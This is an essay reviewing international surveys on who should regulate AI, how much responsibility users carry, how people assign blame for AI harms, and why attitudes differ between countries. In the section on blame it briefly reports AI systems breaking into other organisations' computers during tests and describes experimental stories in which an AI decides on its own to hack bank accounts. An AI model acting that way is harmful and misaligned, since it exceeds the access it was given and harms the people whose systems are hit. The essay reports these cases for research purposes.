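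People chose the first of the two proposals on the screen 56 percent of the time. Being listed first helped a proposal more than coming from a government did, which gives a sense of how small the effect of coming from a government is. The order didn't distort the results, because government proposals were listed first as often as company proposals.

The Indian result calls for extra caution because it depends on the answers of a small group. Few Indians with little schooling took part, so the researchers gave their answers more weight, and some people counted as much as 17 average participants. Without these weights, Indians' preference for government is statistically clear.

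The wording may have made people more likely to choose safety. A proposal to protect "people's safety against AI harms" mentions a danger and offers a remedy, while "technological innovation in AI" sounds abstract. The researchers tried to correct for this with introductory texts that gave examples of what innovation could bring. But no proposal mentioned drawbacks, such as higher costs or a medicine that arrives two years later, and people might have chosen differently if safety had come with them.

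Finally, people could choose only between governments and companies, not co-regulation, which more people supported than government regulation in the Melbourne study. A German who wanted engineers to write the technical standards and officials to check them still had to choose either companies or governments.

### Why other surveys seem to disagree

Two other international surveys appear to contradict each other. The first, by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that respondents generally do not want technology companies to develop AI free of government restrictions. They want the government to decide when AI is safe. Asked to pick three things that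 AI regulation should protect, they put human rights first in every country.

The second survey is *What Do People Want?* (2024), from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. In October 2024, Ejaz, Fletcher and colleagues asked 16,758 people in eight countries who should have greater responsibility for the rules on what content is allowed on various platforms. For social media, search engines, video sites and messaging apps, 61 to 63 percent said the platforms themselves, and 25 to 28 percent said national governments.

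Much of this conflict arises because AlgoSoc asked about product safety, while the Reuters Institute asked about what people may say and see. Someone may want the government to check that products are safe without wanting it to decide what people can say. Governments that set the rules for content can silence their critics, and about 60 percent of the people in the Reuters Institute survey said they distrusted politics in their country.

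The word "responsibility" may have increased the platforms' share. Some people say a platform should be responsible for its content rules because they trust it to write good ones. Others say so because they think the platform caused the problem and should fix it, and they may well want a law that makes it do so. In the same survey, majorities in every country supported holding social media responsible for false information that users post. Ejaz and colleagues point out that people who want more scrutiny of companies do not always want direct government intervention.

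The questions also differed in form. AlgoSoc's respondents agreed or disagreed with separate statements, so they could accept a role for the government without rejecting one for companies. A statement that companies should be free of all restrictions is also easy to reject. But a tendency to agree with everything cannot explain the results, because respondents agreed with one statement for government control and disagreed with one against it.

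Generative AI was the exception in the Reuters Institute survey. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, only 48 percent gave the platforms the greater responsibility, and 39 percent chose the government. The wording cannot explain the difference, because the same people answered the same question about each kind of platform. Ejaz and colleagues suggest that people view generative AI more negatively, or that they see a larger role for governments when a technology is new. It may also matter that a chatbot's company produces the text, whereas a social network mostly passes on what its users write, so a rule about a chatbot's answers is closer to a product safety rule.

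For generative AI, the government was ahead in three of the four countries for which the researchers give a detailed comparison:

| Country | Platforms should have greater responsibility | Government should have greater responsibility | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 36 | 51 | 13 |
| United States | 38 | 46 | 16 |
| Germany | 40 | 43 | 17 |
| Spain | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Average of all eight countries | 48 | 39 | 13 |

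Given the averages, the other four countries (Argentina, Brazil, Japan and South Korea) must have favoured the platforms by roughly 56 to 34 percent on average. This matches the experiment fairly well. Britain, the United States and Germany lean towards government in both studies. Brazil, the only other country in both, leans towards companies in the experiment and belongs to the group that favours platforms on average here. The two teams used different questions, survey companies and topics, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. The small leads in the experiment may therefore be real, even if their exact size depends on question order.

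### Are governments out of step with their citizens?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude from their experiment that the way the world governs AI is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They calculated how popular each of the eight possible combinations of features would be. The most popular was safety rules that governments write and agree internationally, which people would choose about 59 percent of the time. The least popular was national rules that companies write to promote innovation, at about 41 percent. The researchers match the first combination with the EU's AI Act and the second with the current American approach, and place China in between.

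All three powers are judged against the average of seven countries, which is a strange test for a national government. China does well when judged by its own citizens' answers, because its approach roughly matches them. Chinese respondents strongly preferred government rules, had no clear preference between safety and innovation, and preferred national rules to international ones.

The gap between what people want and what the law provides may be wider in Britain than the researchers' focus on the three big powers suggests. British people had a stronger preference for safety than people in the other six countries, and they also preferred government rules, but Britain has no general AI law. However, its existing regulators enforce binding rules in their own fields, so the government does not simply leave AI to the companies.

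The EU's law doesn't fully match public opinion. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 AI systems, including some that the Act bans, some that it treats as high-risk and some that it leaves almost unregulated. People saw a moderate risk in all 48 and wanted rules for every one, but they mostly opposed bans, so they would regulate more systems than the EU does and ban fewer.

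AlgoSoc, by contrast, found that people want only high-risk systems to be regulated. The two results can be reconciled, because few people would defend rules for harmless products in principle, but when Lima and colleagues described particular systems, people did not find any of them harmless. Lima and colleagues think laypeople may have trouble telling the systems' risks apart, which would be a reason not to base laws directly on their answers.

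The case against the United States is the most serious, and there is plenty of recent evidence to test it. Polls by organisations with very different politics suggest that most Americans want more than the federal government's soft law:

- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found in October that 66 percent want more regulation and 12 percent want less. The share who want more had risen by 6 points since December 2025 and included 61 percent of Republicans.
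- In May, Fox News found that 77 percent of registered voters consider federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Most put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, as Balara reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 percent think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Eight percent think it has done too much.
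- In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

The last result is directly relevant to the government's reasoning, because President Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that it would give China an advantage. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80 percent wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and only 9 percent preferred maximum speed with fewer rules. Gallup's question mentioned a drawback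 of regulation, which the experiment did not.

Overriding state laws, as the president wants to do, is unpopular too. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that only 16 percent of likely voters would override them entirely, while half would let states act until Congress passes national rules. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and asked only about a thousand people, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Fifty-two percent of Americans told the Annenberg researchers that the federal government should take the lead, so people seem to be unhappy that it has not done so rather than attached to state regulation.

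One American poll found a much stronger preference for government over companies than the experiment did. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the polling company Verasight reports its June survey of 1,690 adults. If the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49 percent think the government should generally have the final say and 16 percent think the company should. In the experiment, Americans chose government proposals over company proposals only between 52 and 53 percent of the time.

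Verasight counted how many people take each side, while the experiment measured how much it matters to people who writes a rule when they are also considering its purpose and reach. Someone who mildly prefers the government may still pick a company's proposal because it puts safety first. Having the final say in a dispute is also a greater power than writing the first draft. The federal government therefore departs further from what Americans want by neglecting safety rules than by relying on companies, and many Americans might accept company rules if they were strict enough.

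### Do people really mean it?

A sceptical politician could reply that people have barely thought about these questions, and there is good evidence for that. In Verasight's poll, 35 percent were not sure who should have the final say, and 33 percent did not have enough information to judge the regulations that AI companies have proposed. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

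The same people looked far more certain when they weren't given the option of saying they were undecided. 89 percent were in favour of making AI companies publish their safety tests, and 11 percent were against. At least some of those 89 percent were probably guessing. AlgoSoc's researchers, who think governments are ignoring their citizens, also found that many people were ambivalent about regulation.

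Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to deal with AI, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. A voter who wants both strict AI rules and cheaper groceries may vote for the candidate who promises cheaper groceries. This helps explain how a gap between policy and opinion can last in a democracy. It also makes the gap less scandalous, because voters may have accepted it in exchange for something they care about more.

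These opinions may be weak, but they don't seem to be random. Fox News, Gallup, the Associated Press and a progressive polling project asked different questions, and all found large majorities for rules or safeguards, usually in both parties. If people were only guessing, the results would have conflicted. Support has also grown in Navigator's polls as people have heard more about AI, whereas a first impression might have faded. The polls are therefore good evidence that Americans want more safety rules than they have, but most people know too little about the alternatives for the polls to be good evidence for any particular law.

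People's views of the government as a regulator seem less stable than their wish for rules. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, a reversal that followed the change of president. Yet Democrats are also the most supportive of regulation, with 74 percent wanting more of it in Navigator's poll. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found doubt about the government's role among majorities of every age group and education level.

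Americans don't think much better of the companies. In a Verasight survey, only 9 percent said the industry's proposed regulations are mainly designed to protect the public, while 43 percent said they mainly benefit the companies.

People who distrust both governments and companies may prefer that someone else write the rules. Navigator found that Americans most trust independent experts, from outside both the government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. In Gallup's survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the company itself. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard and Harris poll want a bipartisan government agency for AI, which would at least prevent a single party from controlling the rules.

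In the Melbourne study, however, a "dedicated, independent AI regulator" was the least popular of the five options worldwide. The difference from the American results may come from the countries surveyed or from the wording. "Independent experts" brings to mind scientists with no stake in the outcome, while "regulator" may sound like another office to pay for. An independent body that could stop a release would have to be both a group of experts and a regulator, and in practice a government would have to appoint the experts, pay them and give them legal powers.

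## How much responsibility do people think the individual user should carry?

Whoever regulates AI, users still have to make some decisions themselves. Someone with a sore back, for example, has to decide whether to ask a chatbot about ibuprofen and what to do with the answer. There is much less cross-national evidence on how much responsibility people think users should carry than on the roles of governments and companies, because most surveys do not offer the user as an answer. The five possible regulators in the Melbourne study, for instance, did not include the user.

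### What users would have to do

Individual responsibility consists of at least five tasks, and each requires different knowledge.

| Task | What the person needs to know | Is there a real alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use the tool | That it is AI, and how often it is wrong on this kind of question | Usually at home; often not at work or when applying for a job |
| Consent to data use | Who will get the data, and what they could do with it later | Sometimes a setting, otherwise doing without the service |
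| Check the output | What a correct answer looks like, or where to find one | Yes, if a reliable source is at hand and there is time |
| Disclose the use of AI | What the rules require, and what counts as using AI | Yes, but honesty may have a price |
| Complain about harm | That AI was involved, that it made a mistake, and who is responsible | Only if somebody has to respond |

Letting individuals decide whether to use a tool is easiest when the choice is really theirs. The man with the sore back had a choice, since he could have phoned a pharmacist instead. Marta chose only to apply for the job, and a hiring program then ranked her application 212th.

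Disclosure is an unusual responsibility because users already know the most important fact, whether they used AI, and because it mainly protects other people, such as a teacher or a customer. But users often lack a reason to be honest. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57 percent of employees had hidden their use of AI at work or presented its output as their own. If admitting it makes someone look lazy, each employee is safer keeping quiet, even if everyone would be better off with openness. The study also found that 56 percent had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

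Complaining depends on information that other people hold. Marta can't contest the program's ranking if nobody tells her a program was used. She also needs someone with a duty to answer her, so even an individual complaint requires a law, or at least a company with a working complaints office.

### Solove's argument against consent

The best-known criticism of leaving such decisions to individuals comes from privacy law. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, describes a system in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of letting companies use it. Once they consent, a company may do almost anything with the data. Solove thinks people need these rights but doubts they provide much control.

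One reason is that a careful person might manage to study how one company handles data, but thousands of organisations collect it. Another is that people have too little information. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, Solove describes what he would need before giving his data to a single organisation. He would have to review, among other things, its algorithms, the data behind them, its security measures and its agreements for passing data on, and he would also want to talk to the engineers.

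People can make several reasonable decisions to share data and still be harmed by the combined result, which they could not have foreseen when making any one of them. Suppose a woman lets a supermarket record her purchases, a running app record her routes and a pharmacy chatbot keep her questions. The supermarket's records show that she has stopped buying salt, the app's that she now avoids hills, and the chatbot's that she asked whether grapefruit interferes with tablets. Each fact is fairly harmless alone, but a data broker who buys all three can guess that she has a heart condition and sell the guess to an insurer.

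In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove argues that the American and European versions of consent both fail. American companies commonly post a privacy notice and treat everyone who doesn't opt out as having agreed, although those people may simply not have read it. European law requires people to agree actively, which Solove considers better, but it produces so many requests that people stop thinking about them. Shortening the notices doesn't help much, because a notice simple enough to read tends to be too vague to inform anyone.

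Studies of consent notices suggest that many users don't read what they agree to, and that reading it all would take too long. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that Americans would need about 200 hours a year or more to read the privacy policies of the websites they visited. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch later asked 543 students at an American university to sign up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 percent missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Students helping their university with a study may be less careful than usual, but that is unlikely to explain a rate as high as 98 percent.

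The design of a consent notice also affects how people respond to it. In an experiment by Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020), removing the opt-out button from the first page of a cookie banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 40 people took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The case for leaving people a choice

The main reply to Solove is that people want different things. One shopper is happy to exchange her purchase history for a discount, while her neighbour would rather pay the full price. Banning the exchange would take away her discount and protect him only from something he can already refuse. Solove himself thinks that autonomy requires some freedom to make even bad choices, and that replacing consent with detailed government rules would restrict that freedom. He called this problem the "consent dilemma" in an earlier title.

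Others trust the individual more. Thierer (2013) prefers education in digital skills, tools that let people protect themselves, and self-regulation, supported by targeted laws and existing legal remedies. Elvy (2024), in an invited response to Solove, accepts that consent has limits but looks for ways to make it more meaningful.

People should be offered a choice because their tastes differ, but one click should not settle everything. If moving a button changes the answers of about a fifth of people, consent depends partly on the banner designer's skill. Solove therefore proposes that most consent should give companies only a weak and limited permission. Companies would still have to ask fairly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risks. The shopper could keep her discount, but the supermarket probably could not help an insurer guess at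 her heart condition.

This compromise also has a drawback, because a judge or regulator will usually have to decide which expectations and risks are reasonable. People who defend individual choice because they distrust the state will not find this very reassuring.

### Does the argument apply to AI tools?

Solove limits his argument to privacy, and only some of it applies to AI. It applies directly to the data people type into a chatbot. If a company may train future models on these conversations, people have to consent to uses that nobody can fully describe yet.

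Choosing a tool is more manageable because most people have a handful of chatbots to consider, rather than thousands of websites. They also sometimes notice when a chatbot is wrong, for instance when a cake made from its recipe doesn't rise, whereas the woman with the heart condition may never learn why her insurance became more expensive.

Checking the output is more like the privacy problem. Someone who asked a chatbot ten questions a day and took five minutes to check each answer would spend about 300 hours a year checking, more than McDonald and Cranor's estimate for privacy policies. Nobody needs to check everything, since a bad film recommendation wastes an evening at most. But to check only the risky answers, people have to recognise them, and the man with the sore back didn't know that ibuprofen could be a problem with his tablets.

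In practice, many people don't check AI output. In the Melbourne study of 47 countries, 66 percent of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. Of all employees, 42 percent had done so at least sometimes and 24 percent only rarely. Only about half regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output or considering its limitations.

These figures do not separate a birthday card from a safety report, so some of the unchecked use may be sensible. Some of it is not, because 56 percent had made mistakes in their work due to AI, though many of them only rarely. Gillespie and colleagues suspect the true figures are higher, since people do not like to admit carelessness even in an anonymous survey.

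In 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided how much checking a company can expect from a customer. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight. Another page of the airline's website said he could not. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ruled for Moffatt because he had no reason to think that one part of the website was less accurate than another.

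### Do people want these choices?

Most people say they want more control over AI when surveys offer it. In the Melbourne study, 86 percent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if people could opt out of having their data used. This was the most popular of eight safeguards, but six others, including human intervention, accuracy checks and laws, got between 82 and 84 percent. The result therefore shows a general wish for safeguards more than a special attachment to individual choice. The research on privacy notices also suggests that people who want an opt-out may not use it.

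People in all six countries that AlgoSoc surveyed agreed strongly that users should have the right to complain if AI developers do not respect their rights and interests, with no notable differences between countries. Similarly, in a survey by two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 65 percent said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*.

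People can support an extra right without giving anything up, but Ejaz and colleagues also asked respondents in their eight countries to choose between having platforms offer only strong privacy settings and letting users pick their own. For generative AI, 48 percent wanted only strong settings, and almost as many wanted users to choose. South Koreans leaned towards only strong settings, while people in Japan, Argentina and the United States usually preferred to let users choose. Answers were similar for chatbots, search engines and social media, and the researchers suspect that many people had not thought much about the subject.

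Emilija Gagrčin and colleagues surveyed 2,889 people in six EU countries, in a study summarised by The Living Library. Those who saw more personal harm from the collection of their data were less interested in controlling it individually. The researchers think these people may have given up. Some could also have concluded, like Solove, that controlling their data is too big a job for one person and that somebody else should do it.

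### Whom people blame when AI goes wrong

The polling company YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives wrong information. Fifty-four percent blamed the company using the chatbot (the deployer), and 26 percent blamed the developer. Only 3 percent blamed the customer, and another 3 percent blamed no one.

People thus seem to like the rights that come with individual responsibility more than the blame. But YouGov's question describes a customer who, like Moffatt, has little reason to doubt the answer. Respondents might be less forgiving of a lawyer who gives a judge precedents from a chatbot without checking them.

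The same survey asked whether companies should generally be held responsible for their chatbots' errors. Agreement ranged from 57 percent in France to 81 percent in Great Britain. The French were also the least likely to hold companies responsible for wrong information on an ordinary website, at 67 percent compared with 88 percent in Britain, so their lower figure for chatbots doesn't mean they are especially lenient about AI. It also doesn't mean that they blame customers.

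Few people put the main blame on the state. After AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during internal tests in 2026, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible. Fifty-six percent said the company that built and deployed the system, 14 percent said individual researchers or engineers, and 8 percent said government or regulators.

Experiments suggest that people blame users much more when those users control what the AI does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave roughly 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They varied who had chosen the goal and the method, and asked participants to rate the blame from 0 to 100.

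| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

The user in the last version did nothing wrong but got a rating of 49. Some people may think that anyone who uses such a system accepts part of the risk. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), who judged stories about misbehaving AI, often reasoned this way. They faulted the human for not understanding the system's limits or for arguing with it instead of walking away, and one participant said they would have switched to another model.

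Carro and Lagnado also ran a version that mentioned the developer. Participants then saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but they did not see the AI as less of a cause. A survey that leaves out one party can therefore make another look more to blame than people think it is.

An AI system cannot be at fault in court because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm from generative AI and divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user who had prompted the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear any and asked them to divide the fault again. About 36 percent had assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story and had to reassign it to the other parties.

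Three participants gave the same first answer in a story about a leaked manuscript, but then moved the AI's 15 percent in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

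A gave the AI's whole share to the company that deployed it. B raised everyone's share roughly in proportion. C lowered the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. If a court reduced compensation for a $100,000 loss by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under A's division and $75,000 under C's. Some American states award nothing to a victim who is even slightly at fault.

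In 73 percent of the answers where the AI had received blame, a noticeable part of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. But this includes people like B, who may only have wanted the numbers to add up to 100 again. If such proportional changes are excluded, the figure is 27 percent. The lower figure is the better measure of how often people actively shift blame towards individuals, while the higher one shows how often individuals would bear more of the blame than if the deployer took on the AI's whole share. Both figures come from fewer than a hundred answers by Americans in an online panel.

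In one of the stories, a scammer faked a kidnapping using a cloned voice, and the researchers said the scam worked partly because the victim didn't verify the call. Jurors may therefore treat not checking as a fault even when the person who didn't check is the victim.

### Professionals who use AI

People expect far more from a professional who uses AI than from a customer. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, a survey of 500 people, more than 80 percent said that a mental health professional who worked with AI would be responsible for a medical error. But 46 percent said the company that created the program should make sure it was safe, while 27 percent said the professional should. Many respondents would therefore hold a therapist responsible for errors made with a program even though they think the company should make sure it is safe.

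As in the hacking experiment, control affects whom people blame. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* describes a survey about operations that went wrong. When the surgeon made the main decisions, people blamed the surgeon in 49 percent of answers. When a robot malfunctioned while carrying out the surgeon's plan, they blamed the manufacturer in 63 percent. But when the robot made most or all of the decisions, the surgeon was again the most common answer, at 40 percent, ahead of the manufacturer at 25 percent and the hospital at 21 percent. People seem to look for a responsible human even when that human decided very little.

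*From Assistance to Autonomy* reports, in its summary of the research, that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions. Both groups have an obvious interest in their answer, but the doctors have a point that Solove would recognise, because they know medicine but not how the company trained its model. In the focus groups of *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients insisted on having a physician behind every decision. The physicians accepted this but objected that they had no control over how the systems were designed or worked. One would have liked developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely.

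## Why do attitudes differ from one country to another?

When people choose between rules for AI, the British and Germans put safety well ahead of innovation, while people in China and India show little preference between the two. Most Indians trust their country to regulate AI, but most Greeks do not trust theirs. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by culture, income, the strength of the state, party politics and people's ideas about AI. Some of these factors explain differences within a country well but differences between countries poorly.

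### Culture

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored countries on several aspects of their culture. One is uncertainty avoidance, which measures how threatened people feel by unknown or ambiguous situations. The scores used here run from 23 for Denmark to 93 for Poland. People who dislike uncertainty would presumably worry more about AI and want the government to control it.

Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) tested this idea in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, using survey answers from 7,855 people in ten European countries. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked them in November 2019 what worried them about AI and how to make sure that companies develop it ethically. About 58 percent said that "public policy intervention is needed", and 18 percent thought the industry could deal with the issues itself.

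The researchers used a mediation analysis, which checks whether one thing is linked to another through something in between. They tested whether people in countries with more uncertainty avoidance have more worries about AI, and whether people with those worries want different rules. The table gives the results as changes in the odds, which are the number of people who hold a view divided by the number who don't. For example, a 16 percent rise in the odds would raise the share of people who hold a view from 39 percent to 43 percent.

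| Worry about AI | Share who have it | Odds of the worry in a country with 10 more points of uncertainty avoidance | Odds of wanting government rules, if worried | Odds of accepting industry self-regulation, if worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There may be nobody to complain to | 39% | +16% | +38% | −23% |
| It may be unclear who is responsible | 50% | +11% | +39% | +43% |
| AI may discriminate | 44% | no clear difference | +109% | −15% |

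The two worries linked to culture are similar but lead to different preferences. People who worry that nobody will know who is responsible for a self-driving car's accident may accept an answer from the industry, since carmakers and software companies could settle responsibility between them. Those who worry about having nobody to complain to tend to prefer the government, because they need an authority outside the company.

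Each step is statistically significant, but together they make very little difference to support for government rules. In a country that scores ten points higher on uncertainty avoidance, about 4 more people in 100 would worry about having nobody to complain to. People with this worry are about 8 percentage points more likely to want government rules, so it raises support by only about 0.3 points. Including the worry about unclear responsibility brings the total to roughly half a point.

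Overall, uncertainty avoidance had no significant link with wanting government rules, and it was associated with slightly more acceptance of self-regulation. Wilczek and colleagues rightly note that an indirect link can exist without an overall one, because another factor may offset it. But in that case the other factor matters more for how countries differ. The published correlations imply that about 69 percent of Danes and Swedes wanted public policy to intervene, compared with 39 percent of Czechs and Poles, who score much higher on uncertainty avoidance.

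The study also has less information about culture than its 7,855 respondents suggest, because everyone in a country has the same score. The researchers controlled for the type of media system, which sorts the ten countries into five pairs, so their model can estimate the effect of uncertainty avoidance only by comparing countries within a pair. Ireland and the United Kingdom have identical scores, so comparing them provides no evidence. Germany and Austria are 5 points apart, Denmark and Sweden 6, Italy and France 11, and the Czech Republic and Poland 19. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of the evidence on uncertainty avoidance comes from comparing Poles with Czechs, so any other difference between those two countries could be mistaken for an effect of culture.

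The survey also predates ChatGPT by three years, and opinion may have changed since. In 2025 YouGov asked people in seven EU countries, including Poland, whether effective regulation or the development of AI was more important. Between 55 and 73 percent in each country chose regulation. This does not prove that Poles changed their minds, because the alternative to regulation was industry rules in the 2019 question and AI development in YouGov's.

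Cultural differences between countries do not always come with different attitudes to AI. Britain and Germany have cultural scores of 35 and 65, but in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people in both countries preferred safety to innovation by almost the same margin.

### A misread American survey

Wilczek and colleagues support the cultural explanation with an American example. The United States scores rather low on uncertainty avoidance, and they write that Americans lack confidence in government institutions and therefore "prefer industry-led regulation". Their source is a survey that YouGov carried out in June 2018, when few people had studied public opinion on AI governance.

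In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to manage AI in the public's interest. Forty-one percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies", and 26 percent in the federal government. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask who should write the rules. In another question, they grouped companies and governments together, asking how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage certain problems carefully.

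People can have confidence in companies without wanting them to write the rules. Zhang and Dafoe also mention another survey from 2018, in which half of Americans did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and used. In the December 2025 experiment, Americans leaned slightly towards government rules. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey is good evidence that Americans had low confidence in their government on AI before ChatGPT, but it is no evidence that they wanted companies to regulate themselves.

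Culture may still affect attitudes in ways that national scores cannot capture. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* surveyed the values of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers studying for a computer science degree. It linked individualism, egalitarianism and a general dislike of risk to people's attitudes to AI. These values vary a lot within a country, and a single national score hides that variation.

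### Income and expected benefit

People in poorer countries may welcome AI because they expect more from it. Someone who lives hours from the nearest doctor gains more from a health chatbot than someone with a pharmacy around the corner.

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 percent of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. People in emerging economies are also more likely to use AI regularly (80 percent, compared with 58 percent) and to have some training in it.

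The age and education of the people surveyed could explain part of the gap between countries, but not all of it. Younger people and graduates trust AI more, and many emerging economies have young populations. But the differences remain when the researchers control for age and education.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that attitudes may be more favorable in emerging economies because AI offers greater benefits there, and some of their results support this. Half of respondents in emerging economies believe AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 38 percent in advanced economies. Views of the risks are similar across countries, so the difference seems to come from the benefits people expect.

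An experiment in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) casts some doubt on this. In 2019, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India each saw five pairs of imaginary algorithms and chose which of each pair to ban. The algorithms varied at random in their effects on jobs, their use of private data, whether they discriminated, and other features. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of a ban, compared with an algorithm that had the mildest version of that feature. An asterisk marks results too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

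| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | United Kingdom | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that people like the respondent lose their jobs | 15 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Passes on private data without consent | 22 | 14 | −3* | 9* | 8 |
| Discriminates | 17 | 10 | 9 | 4* | 2* |

New jobs did not sway people in poorer countries more than they swayed Germans or Britons, as would be expected if hopes of economic gain explained the poorer countries' more favourable view of AI. Countries differed more clearly on privacy and discrimination, which mattered most in Germany. Ehret relates this to the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that people care more about non-material values once their society is rich.

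Chile does not fit the pattern well, because Chileans objected to discrimination about as much as the British did but did not seem to mind the misuse of private data. The British also rank higher than the Germans on Inglehart's index, which would predict stronger reactions, but they reacted less strongly to both harms. The samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country, all of them volunteers from online panels, so some of these results may be due to chance. The Indian sample was also only 30 percent female and mostly urban and educated.

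Still, the much larger experiment of 2025 found a similar contrast. People in Germany and Britain put safety well ahead of innovation, while people in India and China hardly did. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth through technology. Income cannot fully explain the difference, because South Africa and Brazil are in the same World Bank income group as China, yet people there clearly preferred safety.

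The surveys and Ehret's experiment may conflict less than they seem to. When a survey presents possible harms one at a time, people almost everywhere say they are concerned. A choice between two algorithms shows how much of something else people would give up to avoid a harm, and they may differ on that even if they agree about the danger. The jobs in Ehret's experiment are also only one kind of benefit, and someone who lives far from a doctor may care more about the health chatbot.

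"Emerging economy" is also only a rough proxy for poverty. The six emerging economies with the most consistently positive attitudes include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer than some countries in the advanced group. Among advanced economies, Norway, Switzerland, Singapore, Israel and Latvia have comparatively high trust in AI. Few people in a country as rich as Switzerland need AI to escape poverty. People in some of these countries may expect large benefits for other reasons, such as a strong technology industry. If so, expected benefit explains their trust, and income is only a rough guide to how much benefit people expect.

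The explanation also fits trust in AI better than trust in regulators, because Pew's ranking of countries by trust in regulators does not follow income.

### State capacity

A government that cannot inspect factories will probably struggle to inspect algorithms. People who know this might prefer rules from companies, which at least understand the product. Lundgren and Tallberg offer this as a reason why Brazilians slightly preferred company rules in their experiment and South Africans leaned the same way.

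They support the idea with a study of foreign aid in Uganda by Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Michael Findley (2016), which compared Ugandans' support for aid projects with their support for government programmes. Aid donors are a poor substitute for technology companies, because a foreign donor that pays for a clinic does not usually make money from the patients, whereas a company that writes the rules for its own chatbot has a direct interest in making them lenient.

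India fits this theory least well. It is the poorest of the seven countries, and its enforcement of digital rules is uneven. Like South Africans, Indians have much more confidence in technology companies than in their government. If the theory were right, India should be among the countries most in favour of company rules. Instead, Indians leaned towards the government by about 2 points, although this lead is too small to be sure of.

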